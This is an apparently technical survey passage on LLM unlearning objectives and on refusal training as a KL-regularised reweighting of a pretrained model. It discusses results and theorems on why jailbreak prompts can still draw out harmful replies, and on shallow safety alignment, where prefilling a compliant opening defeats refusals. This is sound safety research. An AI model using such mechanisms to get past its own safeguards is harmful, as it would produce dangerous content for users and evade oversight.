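Suppose training lowers only the logit of "mechanic". If its probability falls from 0.70 to 0.10, the total for the other answers rises from 0.30 to 0.90, so each of them triples. "Teacher" rises to 0.45, "doctor" to 0.30 and "I don't know" to 0.15. The model now states a falsehood 75% of the time, up from 25%. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) applies the same proportional rule to single tokens, and points out that the token that gains the most probability may be a synonym of the forgotten word.

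The rule is only an approximation, because gradient ascent also changes the other logits. Under the update formula, each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so in the first step the logit of "teacher" rises three times as much as the logit of "I don't know". This widens the gap between them and makes the next increases even more unequal. The last two columns of the table show this process computed in very small steps.

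| Answer | Before | Only the logit of "mechanic" lowered | Gradient ascent until "mechanic" is at 0.10 | Gradient ascent until it is at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Teacher | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Doctor | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| I don't know | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Between the last two columns, "doctor" and "I don't know" lose probability, although nobody trained against them, and "I don't know" ends up less likely than it was originally. Almost all the lost probability moves to the answer that was already second most likely. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that an update against one output always raises the probability of the most likely other output, and that the concentration gets worse when the target is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces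 the effect in a simple softmax classifier, so it does not depend on anything specific to language. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences.

In this four-answer case, NPO passes through exactly the same distributions as gradient ascent, only more slowly, because the weight W multiplies the entire gradient for an example. Its advantage is that it practically stops before reaching the last column. With many examples, the two methods take different routes because W differs from one example to the next, but both still tend to move probability towards the most likely alternative.

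Whether that matters depends on the most likely alternative. In the table, it is a false answer. If it had been "he repaired cars", training would have shifted probability to the same secret in different words. In real models, the second most likely answer is often a paraphrase. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives an example from TOFU, a question about which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. After NPO, the probability score for the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and its ROUGE-L overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still replied that "she mainly writes in English".

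English is an easy guess, so this reply alone is weak evidence. The same paper therefore used a second language model to judge how similar many replies were to the originals, and found NPO's considerably closer in meaning than a retrained model's. It also tracked groups of alternative replies during training. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the most likely group more probable. Under gradient ascent this effect later faded as the whole model broke down, but under NPO the paraphrases stayed more probable.

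### What later variants changed

Current methods still build on gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO as they stood by 2024. Most later objectives change one part of the approach and keep the rest.

SimNPO, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, removes the reference model. They observe that W is close to 1 for every example at first, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent in the early epochs and does much of its damage then. NPO also measures progress by distance from the original model, which says little about how strongly the model had memorised each answer. SimNPO uses the average log-probability per token instead:

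L_SimNPO = −(2/β) log σ( −(β/|y|) log π(y|x) − γ )

where |y| is the length of the reply and γ is an optional margin, normally zero. The weight on each example now depends on its length and current probability from the first step. For 5% of TOFU, forget quality rose from 0.79 under NPO to 0.99, with utility almost unchanged at 0.58 against 0.57. On the Harry Potter books, SimNPO scored 48.3 on the questions to be retained, where NPO scored 23.7.

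Other tests reverse the ranking. When *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* compared methods on 10% of TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO matched the retrained model's forgetting score of 0.57, but SimNPO reached only 0.18, not far from the 0.01 of a model that had forgotten nothing. The two papers used different models, metrics and tuning, so I don't think either settles which objective is better. A developer would have to compare the two objectives on their own model.

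BLUR-NPO changes how the forget and retain terms combine. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, measured the angle between the two gradients during NPO training on the BBC articles and found that they mostly pointed in conflicting directions. A fixed λ then lets the priority switch back and forth from step to step. BLUR gives forgetting priority: among the models that minimise the forget loss, it looks for the one with the lowest retain loss. With f for the forget loss and r for the retain loss, each update follows

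γ∇f + ∇r − (∇f·∇r / ‖∇f‖²) ∇f

The last term removes the part of the retain gradient that would help or hinder forgetting. The paper reports gains of 19% in unlearning and 11.7% in utility over the best earlier methods on the BBC articles. But BLUR-NPO still uses NPO's forget loss, so it also has the squeezing effect.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* proposes two bootstrapping methods that target that effect. One trains against a mixture of the forgotten token and the model's own most likely tokens. The other samples whole replies that the model is confident in and adds them to the forget set. In the four-answer example, a mixture with half the weight on "mechanic" and half spread over the two most likely answers reduces the first push in favour of "teacher" from 0.15 to 0.06, below the 0.10 for "doctor". The measured gains are modest. On 10% of TOFU with the 8-billion-parameter model,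 the version that samples whole replies had a combined score for forgetting and utility of 0.64, against 0.63 for NPO and 0.65 for retraining. On 1%, the scores were 0.49, 0.44 and 0.62 respectively.

Simpler methods modify gradient ascent itself. Weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's term by a power of that token's probability, so tokens that are already unlikely contribute little. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes smoothed gradient ascent, which mixes in ordinary training on normal data to steady the updates.

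### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, has no answer probabilities in its loss at all. Li and colleagues introduced it together with the WMDP benchmark, and it works on activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes inside its layers as it reads each token. Let M(t) be the activation at one chosen layer for token t, and M₀(t) the activation in the original model. RMU minimises

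average over forget text of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

The vector u has a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c makes the target large. The first term moves activations on hazardous text towards this meaningless target, which makes them hard for later layers to use. The second term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

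Steering activations in this way affects the output distribution indirectly. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, show theoretically that it lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical replies. In the example, RMU would tend to flatten the four probabilities instead of promoting "teacher". Complete flattening would put each answer at 0.25, so the model would still say "mechanic" a quarter of the time and state a falsehood half the time.

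WMDP scores are consistent with this. In Zephyr-7B, an open model, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Random guessing would score 25% on either set. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Near-chance accuracy doesn't prove that the distribution is flat, since a model that always chose option A would score about the same.

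RMU causes large losses in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set, but these losses are hard to see in the overall MMLU score. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single token from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can make the model misbehave, and it adds random noise during training to reduce this. Dang and colleagues found that RMU works less well in middle and later layers, while their Adaptive RMU is effective in most layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs all features of an activation, including those shared with harmless topics, and proposes disturbing only selected ones.

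### Side effects of training against fixed answers

Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO all train repeatedly against the same stored answers, and the most visible side effect is gibberish. When asked about the professions of Nakamura's parents, a model trained with gradient ascent repeated the word "always" over and over. It scored zero on all three of TOFU's leakage measures, which would count as perfect forgetting. NPO is usually more fluent, but Fan and colleagues found repeated text in some of its replies too. In the bus route test, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that BLUR-NPO produced the opening of a prayer under greedy decoding.

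Invented facts are harder to classify as a fault, since a retrained model may invent answers too. But gradient ascent can make one false answer far more probable than a retrained model would. The most extreme example in the table is "teacher", with a probability of 0.82. Bad replies can also occur without fixed answers. Scholten and colleagues report that their method, partial model collapse, which trains on replies sampled from the model, produced gibberish, invented facts and refusals.

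Their experiments provide better evidence for two less visible effects, the first of which is on ordinary text. A forget set consists mostly of common words, and training against "mechanic" in one answer should not make the word less likely in an article about engines. Scholten and colleagues measured the probabilities of tokens from TOFU's forget set in 100 Wikipedia passages, comparing each unlearned model with one trained only on the retain set. After NPO, the probabilities were lower by 0.12 on average, and many tokens fell from nearly 1 to 0. After partial model collapse, the differences were small and centred on zero.

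Unlearning can also make an answer so improbable that its low probability reveals that it was removed. In the last column of the four-answer table, "mechanic" is the least likely of the four, so anyone who compared the probabilities could identify it as the answer the developer had removed. A retrained model would not show this pattern, because nothing in its training would make "mechanic" less likely than any other job.

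Scholten and colleagues tested for this by turning 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice form. They reworded the correct answers so the test would not depend on the exact sentences used in training, and scored each option by the probability the model gave it. They always chose the least likely option. For the NPO model, this rule was highly accurate on questions where the lowest probability was very small. There was no such pattern for partial model collapse. The sample is small and comes from one benchmark, and the rule works only if the correct answer is among the options. Even so, the result shows that lowering an answer's probability further can make the answer easier to identify.

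Results on MUSE are similar. Its privacy score measures how easily someone can detect that a model was trained on the forget set, with zero set to the level of a model retrained without that data. For the BBC articles, Fan and colleagues report a score of −98.7 before unlearning and +108.9 after NPO, which is slightly further from zero in the opposite direction. SimNPO reduced the overshoot to 72.9.

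## Refusal training as a reweighting of the pretrained model

Most unlearning objectives lower the probability of stored answers, and the softmax determines what replaces them. Refusal training usually uses reinforcement learning from feedback, with a reward function that scores a polite refusal of a harmful request above instructions for carrying it out. The standard objective has a closed-form optimum, which is the pretrained model's output distribution with the probabilities of its outputs reweighted.

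### The objective and its optimum

Let π₀ be the model before this stage, known as the reference model, and let r(x, y) be the reward for reply y to prompt x. The reference is usually a pretrained model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, training looks for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = average of r(x, y) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The positive constant β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

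To find the optimum, first write both terms as one sum over replies:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the expression in square brackets does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own total, Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), turns it into a proper distribution:

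π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting Z(x)π\*(y|x) for the square brackets gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a version of this proof for a finite set of replies, along with the result that any other distribution scores below the maximum by β times its KL divergence from π\*.

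*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to approach this optimum. Methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) follow estimated gradients of J, while methods such as DPO fit the formula for π\* directly. Solving that formula for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z. When DPO compares two replies to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel, leaving the difference between two log ratios in its loss.

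### Reward as evidence

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats π₀ as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π\* as the posterior. In the paper's example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π\* is the reference distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A reply with a 1% chance of being inoffensive keeps 1% of its probability under π₀ before rescaling. A smaller β makes the evidence stronger, and halving β squares exp(r/β) for every reply.

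Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the KL penalty is needed. Without it, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring reply, or splits it among several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and cite work on translation, dialogue and other tasks in which pure reward maximisation made text less fluent and less varied. The Bayesian reading is a mathematical identity, so it holds whatever the reward measures, even if the reward is poor evidence about what people want.

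### Why no reply becomes impossible

Because exponentials are always positive, any reply with nonzero probability under π₀ and a finite reward also has nonzero probability under π\*. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call training with this property support-preserving, where the support is the set of replies with nonzero probability. The converse also holds, because the penalty prevents the trained model from giving any probability to a reply that the reference rules out (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), so ideal refusal training leaves the support unchanged.

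How much probability remains depends on the reward gap. For two groups of replies, each with a single reward, Z cancels:

odds of harmful after training = odds before × exp(−gap/β)

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply to a certain request with probability 0.2, so the odds of a harmful reply are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If harmless replies score 10β higher than harmful ones, training multiplies these odds by e^(−10), or about 0.000045. The new odds are about 0.000011, or about 11 harmful replies per million such requests.

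| Reward gap | Factor applied to the odds | Harmful replies per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200,000 |
| 5β | 0.0067 | 1,700 |
| 10β | 0.000045 | 11 |
| 20β | 0.000000002 | 0.0005 |

At a gap of 10β, a tester who drew a hundred samples would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing a harmful reply. A service that received 100,000 such requests would have a 68% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. The harmful rate also depends on the prompt. If another wording made the reference model comply 99.9% of the time, the same gap would leave a harmful rate of 4.3%.

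The reweighting also preserves the relative probabilities of harmful replies that have the same reward. If one such reply was three times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards.

The KL penalty makes a harmful-reply probability of exactly zero score slightly worse than a tiny one, but the difference is far too small to matter in practice. In the example, a model that never gave a harmful reply would score only 0.000011β below the optimum.

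### Multiplying evidence in and dividing it out

Refusal training keeps everything the reference model had learned and multiplies its probability for each reply by a factor based on that reply's reward. This factor acts as new evidence about the model's outputs, whereas the Bayesian deletion formula divides out old evidence about its parameters.

This difference affects how each change could be reversed. Someone who knew the rewards and β could recover the reference distribution exactly by dividing π\* by exp(r/β) and rescaling. In the example, multiplying the odds by e^10 brings back the original 0.25. Reversing a Bayesian deletion requires the likelihood of the forget set, and computing that likelihood requires the deleted data. Ideal refusal training therefore suppresses what ideal deletion would remove, though real networks only approximate either formula.

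### When a prompt can bring the behaviour back

A behaviour that is unlikely on one prompt may be more likely on another. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under four assumptions, some prompt will always bring back an unwanted behaviour.

1. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and a model's behaviour is the average score of the next sentence it produces.
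2. The model's distribution over whole texts is a mixture, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, in which P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and the weight α is above zero.
3. P₋ stays bad. Whatever the prompt, its average score is at most γ, which is a negative number.
4. The two components remain distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each further sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than d on average, measured in log probability. (The paper writes β for d, which has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.)

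The conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the model continues as P₋ are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

The fourth premise guarantees that for any n there is a text of n sentences that multiplies these odds by more than e^(dn). Suppose the odds start at one in a million and d is 5, so each sentence multiplies them by about 148. They reach 0.00015 after one sentence, 0.022 after two and 3.3 after three, at which point P₋ has 77% of the weight. Because P₋ stays bad after every prompt, the model's average score then approaches that of P₋. Wolf and colleagues show that the score falls below γ + ε for some prompt of length

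(1/d) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences

Reducing α, the weight of the bad component, increases the prompt length needed to elicit bad behavior only logarithmically. Making that component a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/d sentences, or fewer than two when d is 5. Choosing the best-behaved of n samples adds (log n)/d sentences, which is less than one for 64 samples at the same d. A fixed instruction to behave well raises the required length roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user needs more text than in a single prompt.

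For two behaviours in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives about one to seven sentences. Nobody can extract the real P₋ from a model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to show the bad behaviour. When they gave Llama 2 13B Chat text typical of that copy, its behaviour deteriorated after roughly three sentences, about as many as the theory predicted. The experiment shows that a chat model can take on a style from its context, but not that its distribution splits into the two required components.

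They also estimated d to be about five times smaller in the pretrained model than in the chat model. They therefore conjectured that refusal training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. They left the conjecture open, and two behaviours in one model family provide little evidence for it.

Critics reply that the result depends mostly on the mixture premise. Any distribution is a mixture of some kind, but the theorem requires a component that is bad after every prompt and whose weight the prompt can keep increasing. A positive probability of bad behaviour is not enough. If a model ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence 1% of the time, no prompt can raise that probability above 1%. A model that disregards part of its prompt, or that can switch back to good behaviour halfway through a text, may also violate the premises. The paper's abstract states that,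 "within the limits of this framework", such prompts exist for any behaviour with a finite probability. Readers could easily take this as a more general claim than the theorem supports.

The KL-regularised optimum does not supply the missing premises. If the reward gap were 10β on every prompt, a harmful reply would reach even odds only where the reference model's odds were about 22,000 to 1 in favour of giving one. Whether such prompts exist depends on the reference model, and a positive probability of a harmful reply is not enough to show that they do. In practice the gap also varies across prompts, because a reward function may score replies to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately.

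### A geometric argument

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without splitting the model into good and bad components. They divide each prompt into a concept (what it is about) and a query (how the user asks). An attacker may change the query but not the concept. They assume that the concept alone determines which replies are possible, while the query changes only their probabilities. They also assume that harmful replies remain possible after refusal training, and they attribute this to the KL penalty.

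For one harmful concept with n possible replies, each output distribution is a point in the space of all distributions over those replies. The harmful zone contains every point at which harmful replies have a total probability of at least p. Su and colleagues assume that an attacker can move the model's point up to a distance ε towards this zone. Training involves chance, so they treat the trained model as a random point, and prove that the attacker succeeds with probability at least

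1 − γₛ × [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the quantity *a* increases with the number of harmful replies. The bracketed term approximates the fraction of the whole space that the attacker cannot reach. The factor γₛ is the highest density of trained models in that safe region, relative to a uniform distribution over the whole space.

With 1,001 possible replies, 501 of them harmful, and p = 5%, a is about 65, so the safe region has almost no volume and a model picked uniformly at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But developers train models to reach that small region, and γₛ grows when they succeed. If every trained model landed in the safe region, the density of models there would be high enough to push the bound to zero or below, and the theorem would guarantee the attacker nothing. Su and colleagues state the condition that trained models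 must not be concentrated in an extremely safe area, but their heading for the theorem, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", omits it.

The calculation also depends on how many different harmful texts exist, whereas users are affected by how probable those texts are. A single refusal sentence can have 99.99% of the probability even if millions of harmful replies are possible. The conclusion therefore depends largely on the assumption about the attacker's reach, and the theorem does not establish how large ε is for any real model.

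In a separate theorem in the same paper, Su and colleagues prove that a pretrained model that imitates its training data well will also imitate the harmful part. Their bound on the error for harmful prompts is the bound on the average error divided by the share of prompts that are harmful. For Llama 2, they cite a figure of 0.2% of training documents as a very loose lower bound on that share. If the share were 0.2%, the bound for harmful prompts would be 500 times the average bound.

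Their proposed remedy changes the prior. For harmful prompts, the KL penalty compares the trained model with the reference model's replies to a safer version of the prompt, for instance one that begins with a reminder about ethical standards. The optimum becomes

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x_safe) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

If the reminder reduced the reference model's harmful rate from 0.2 to 0.02 in the earlier example, the final rate would fall from 11 per million to about 0.9. Su and colleagues say the new objective can erase harmful replies altogether, but this requires the reference model to give them a probability of exactly zero after the reminder, which a softmax never does.

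They tested a DPO version of the idea on two collections of harmful requests, each presented directly and through ten kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench. The improvement depended on the wording of the reminder. The least effective of the four wordings left the HarmBench rate almost unchanged at 41.9% and raised the AdvBench rate slightly, to 29.0%. All these figures come from greedy decoding, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the distribution.

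### How real training departs from the ideal

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can fail: developers may specify the wrong target distribution, or the model may not reach it. Errors in the reward function produce a wrong target. Suppose that, in the earlier example, harmful replies with a total probability of 0.001 use wording that the reward function scores as harmless. Training then doesn't suppress them, and at the optimum they make up about 1,250 replies per million, over a hundred times as many as all the correctly scored harmful replies together. A larger reward gap for the correctly scored ones would hardly change the total, so errors in the reward function can matter far more than the size of β.

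Stopping training early leaves the model short of its target. In the example, the reference model scores 1.78β below the optimum, while a model that still gives harmful replies 1% of the time scores 0.058β below it. A developer watching the average score might reasonably stop at the second model, which has made 97% of the possible improvement but gives harmful replies almost 900 times as often as π\*. Training also relies on samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which applies the reward at the end of each sampled reply and estimates the KL penalty token by token. A reply that occurs 11 times in a million will seldom appear among those samples.

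Some developers weaken the KL penalty or drop it. Matrenok and colleagues report that several recent methods, used mainly to train models on tasks with checkable answers, omit it so that the model can change more. Other work finds that a carefully designed penalty improves training. Without the penalty, the ideal optimum gives zero probability to every reply that scores below the best. In a real network, the softmax keeps harmful replies possible even without the penalty, so the KL formula's contribution is an estimate of how probable they would be after ideal training.

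A perfect filter gives unacceptable replies zero probability, which finite rewards cannot do. Korbak and colleagues describe a target that multiplies π₀ by 1 for acceptable replies and by 0 for all others. Drawing new samples until a perfect filter accepts one produces exactly this distribution. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient prompt filter can be perfect in every case. Its proof constructs a special model and harmful prompts that such a filter cannot tell from innocent ones, so it does not show how often filters fail on ordinary models.

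One of the filters that Dutt and colleagues tested drew up to 64 replies to each adversarial prompt and returned the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. For the largest model in their main results, with 120 billion parameters, the rate of harmful replies was 24% with one sample, 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. They interpret the levelling-off as a floor that follows from support-preserving training. The data are weak evidence for that explanation, because a filter that reliably detected harm would fail only when all 64 replies were harmful. The remaining 9% more likely reflects mistakes by the filter or the keyword-based judge, or prompts to which the model nearly always gave a harmful reply. The filter also had to return one of the sampled replies. A filter that could substitute a fixed refusal could reach zero by refusing every request, including harmless ones.

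## How refusal training and unlearning differ and overlap

The formula for ideal refusal training gives a probability for each whole reply, but it doesn't show at which tokens a trained model differs from the original. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that most of the change occurs in the first few tokens. Many unlearning objectives train against an entire stored answer, so they can change later tokens much more than refusal training does.

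### Change concentrated in the first tokens

Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused. They fed each answer, token by token, to a chat model and to the pretrained model it came from. At each position k they computed

KL( π_chat(next token | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(next token | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, this divergence was much higher at the first few positions than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned and base versions of each model predict its next token similarly. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

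The chat models' refusals also open in very few ways. On the same instructions, Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Starting a reply with a refusal greatly reduces harmful replies even in a model without safety training. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but only to 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For pretrained Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%, which is below the Gemma chat model's 2.1% without a supplied opening. The effect was weaker when the opening did not commit the model to refusing. With "I apologize" alone, both pretrained models still gave harmful replies to about 14% of the instructions.

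A model can therefore become safe on ordinary prompts by changing only how its replies begin. The table compares this with changing only how they continue, using invented probabilities for one harmful request. It assumes that a reply that opens with a refusal never turns harmful.

| Model | Compliant opening | Harmful content after a compliant opening | Harmful replies overall |
|---|---|---|---|
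| Original | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| Only the opening changed | 0.1% | 95% | 0.095% |
| Only the continuation changed | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |

A tester who samples replies to this request could hardly distinguish the two changed models, but they behave very differently once something makes them start a reply compliantly. Real chat models resembled the one with only the opening changed. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. The problem with the model that had only the continuation changed is that it still begins 80% of its replies as if to help and then has to produce something else.

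The KL-regularised optimum would reweight continuations as well as openings, so the change would not be shallow. After a compliant opening, the original model in the table avoids harmful content 5% of the time. If harmless replies score 10β higher than harmful ones, an ideally trained model would avoid it 99.9% of the time.

Qi and colleagues explain why real training falls short. In supervised fine-tuning, people write replies that refuse from the start, and would find it unnatural to write one that starts harmfully and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the reward applies to the model's own samples. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training can barely penalise what would follow one. Qi and colleagues showed that adding examples of recovery from a harmful start increases the divergence at later positions.

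### Why later tokens may learn little

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose a cause in the gradients. They start from a property they call autoregressive consistency, which means that after some position in a reply, the pretrained model gives each next token of that reply a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. They assume this holds for both refusals and harmful replies.

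Supervised fine-tuning raises the logit of each target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, the increase is proportional to 0.98. For a later word that the model already predicts with 95% probability, it is proportional to 0.05. The pretrained model can already complete a refusal once it has the opening, so there is little left for it to learn from the later words.

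Lyu and colleagues prove that at late positions the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the weights affect the logits. They extend the result to repeated steps of supervised fine-tuning or DPO. If the learning rate is small enough and certain derivatives stay bounded, the probabilities at these positions remain close to those of the pretrained model.

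Their measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. On 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful reply, two pretrained Llama models became much more confident after the first few tokens, but the average probability of the next token levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues reasonably point out that 0.5 is high for an exact word in ordinary prose, but it is too low for the theorem to be of much use. The proof limits a squared norm, which measures how strongly the softmax responds to its logits, to 2ε. At a probability of 0.5 the limit is 1, but the squared norm can't exceed 0.25 for any distribution, so the limit is informative only where the next token has a probability above 0.875. The argument explains why the models should learn less from later tokens, but not how much less.

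Small gradients also explain refusals better than harmful replies. Supervised refusal training usually contains no harmful replies, so the later tokens of those replies stay the same mainly because the training doesn't penalize them. DPO does include harmful replies, so small gradients could matter there.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, offer a rival account in which later tokens still have something to learn but the training signal weakens with position. They argue that early tokens affect every later prediction, so parameters that matter for those tokens receive gradients from many terms of the loss. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that divergence from the pretrained model fell from about 1.8 at early positions to 0.5 at late ones.

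They then looked for tokens that the pretrained model favoured more than the chat model did, which were mostly punctuation and formatting. Penalising these tokens during decoding cut the rate of harmful replies after a four-token harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%. This is good evidence that later probabilities matter for safety, but it doesn't show why training left them as they were, since the penalty would work under either explanation.

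### Training that reaches further into the reply

Several methods from 2026 reportedly produce deeper change. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, sort pairs of safe and unsafe replies from easy to hard and train with DPO in three stages, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next. They measured how much training reduced the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 under standard DPO, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 under their method, which makes it about 8,100 times less likely.

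The figure of 3.3 suggests that standard DPO also reaches beyond the opening, probably because it trains directly against a harmful reply. Some of the extra depth may come just from resetting the reference, which lets the model move further from where it started. But an earlier curriculum method also resets the reference, and it was less safe than the new method on every benchmark for unfamiliar requests. Averaged over three models, the new method reduced harmful replies on those benchmarks from 23.5% under standard DPO to 9.9%.

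*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that write out their reasoning before answering. It rewards an explicit safety check, harmless content in both the reasoning and the answer, agreement between the two, and useful advice. The trained model's divergence from the original stays high throughout replies to harmful prompts and low on general tasks. Learning to write safety analyses could produce that pattern by itself, so the results on a benchmark that grades reasoning separately are more informative. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a single reward for safe replies scored 98.8 for its answers but 27.3 for its reasoning. With the *SAVeR²* method, the scores were 98.9 and 77.9.

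Safety can also improve without deeper change. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the model begin each turn with a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision to comply or refuse. They found that training mainly affected this brief deliberation. Even before training, forcing the decision to "refuse" gave a safe reply in every case.

Training Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that only checked whether the decision was correct raised its average safety across five sets of multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 90.4%. But it also raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, from 10.0% to 20.4%.

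### Unlearning with a refusal as its target

A developer can also use a refusal as the target of unlearning, which avoids leaving the replacement answer to the softmax. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, do this with a method called JensUn++. It compares distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. This bound prevents the loss from growing without limit, as it can under gradient ascent.

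On the forget set, JensUn++ compares the model's next-token distribution with one that puts all the probability on the next token of a refusal. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives that token no probability, about 0.22 at a probability of 0.5, and zero at 1. On the retain set, the target is the original model's own distribution. On both sets, half the weight goes to the first token, because a wrong first token changes everything that follows.

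Putting so much weight on the first token might make the change shallow, so JensUn++ sometimes inserts the beginning of the forgotten answer before the refusal. If the answer is "73 seconds after liftoff", a training example might contain "73 seconds" and then switch to "I am unable to verify this information". The model also learns to prefer the first word of the refusal at each inserted position. Qi and colleagues used a similar idea to deepen refusal training, so unlearning and refusal training are nearly the same here.

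JensUn++ also rebalances its losses during training. The forget loss has large gradients at first, when the model still matches the original on the retain set, and small gradients later. The method therefore multiplies the forget loss by the ratio of the retain gradient's size to the forget gradient's size, both measured at the logits, so that fixed weights set the trade-off between the two losses.

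### What SUITE tests

Peleg and colleagues also built SUITE, a benchmark that tests each fact with three types of question. It covers 25 facts on each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

- A direct question names the topic, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart.
- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
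- An indirect question requires an extra step, such as how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

Every question has 15 variants, and training and testing use different ones. Indirect questions appear only in testing. A fact counts as forgotten only if a judge finds it in none of the replies.

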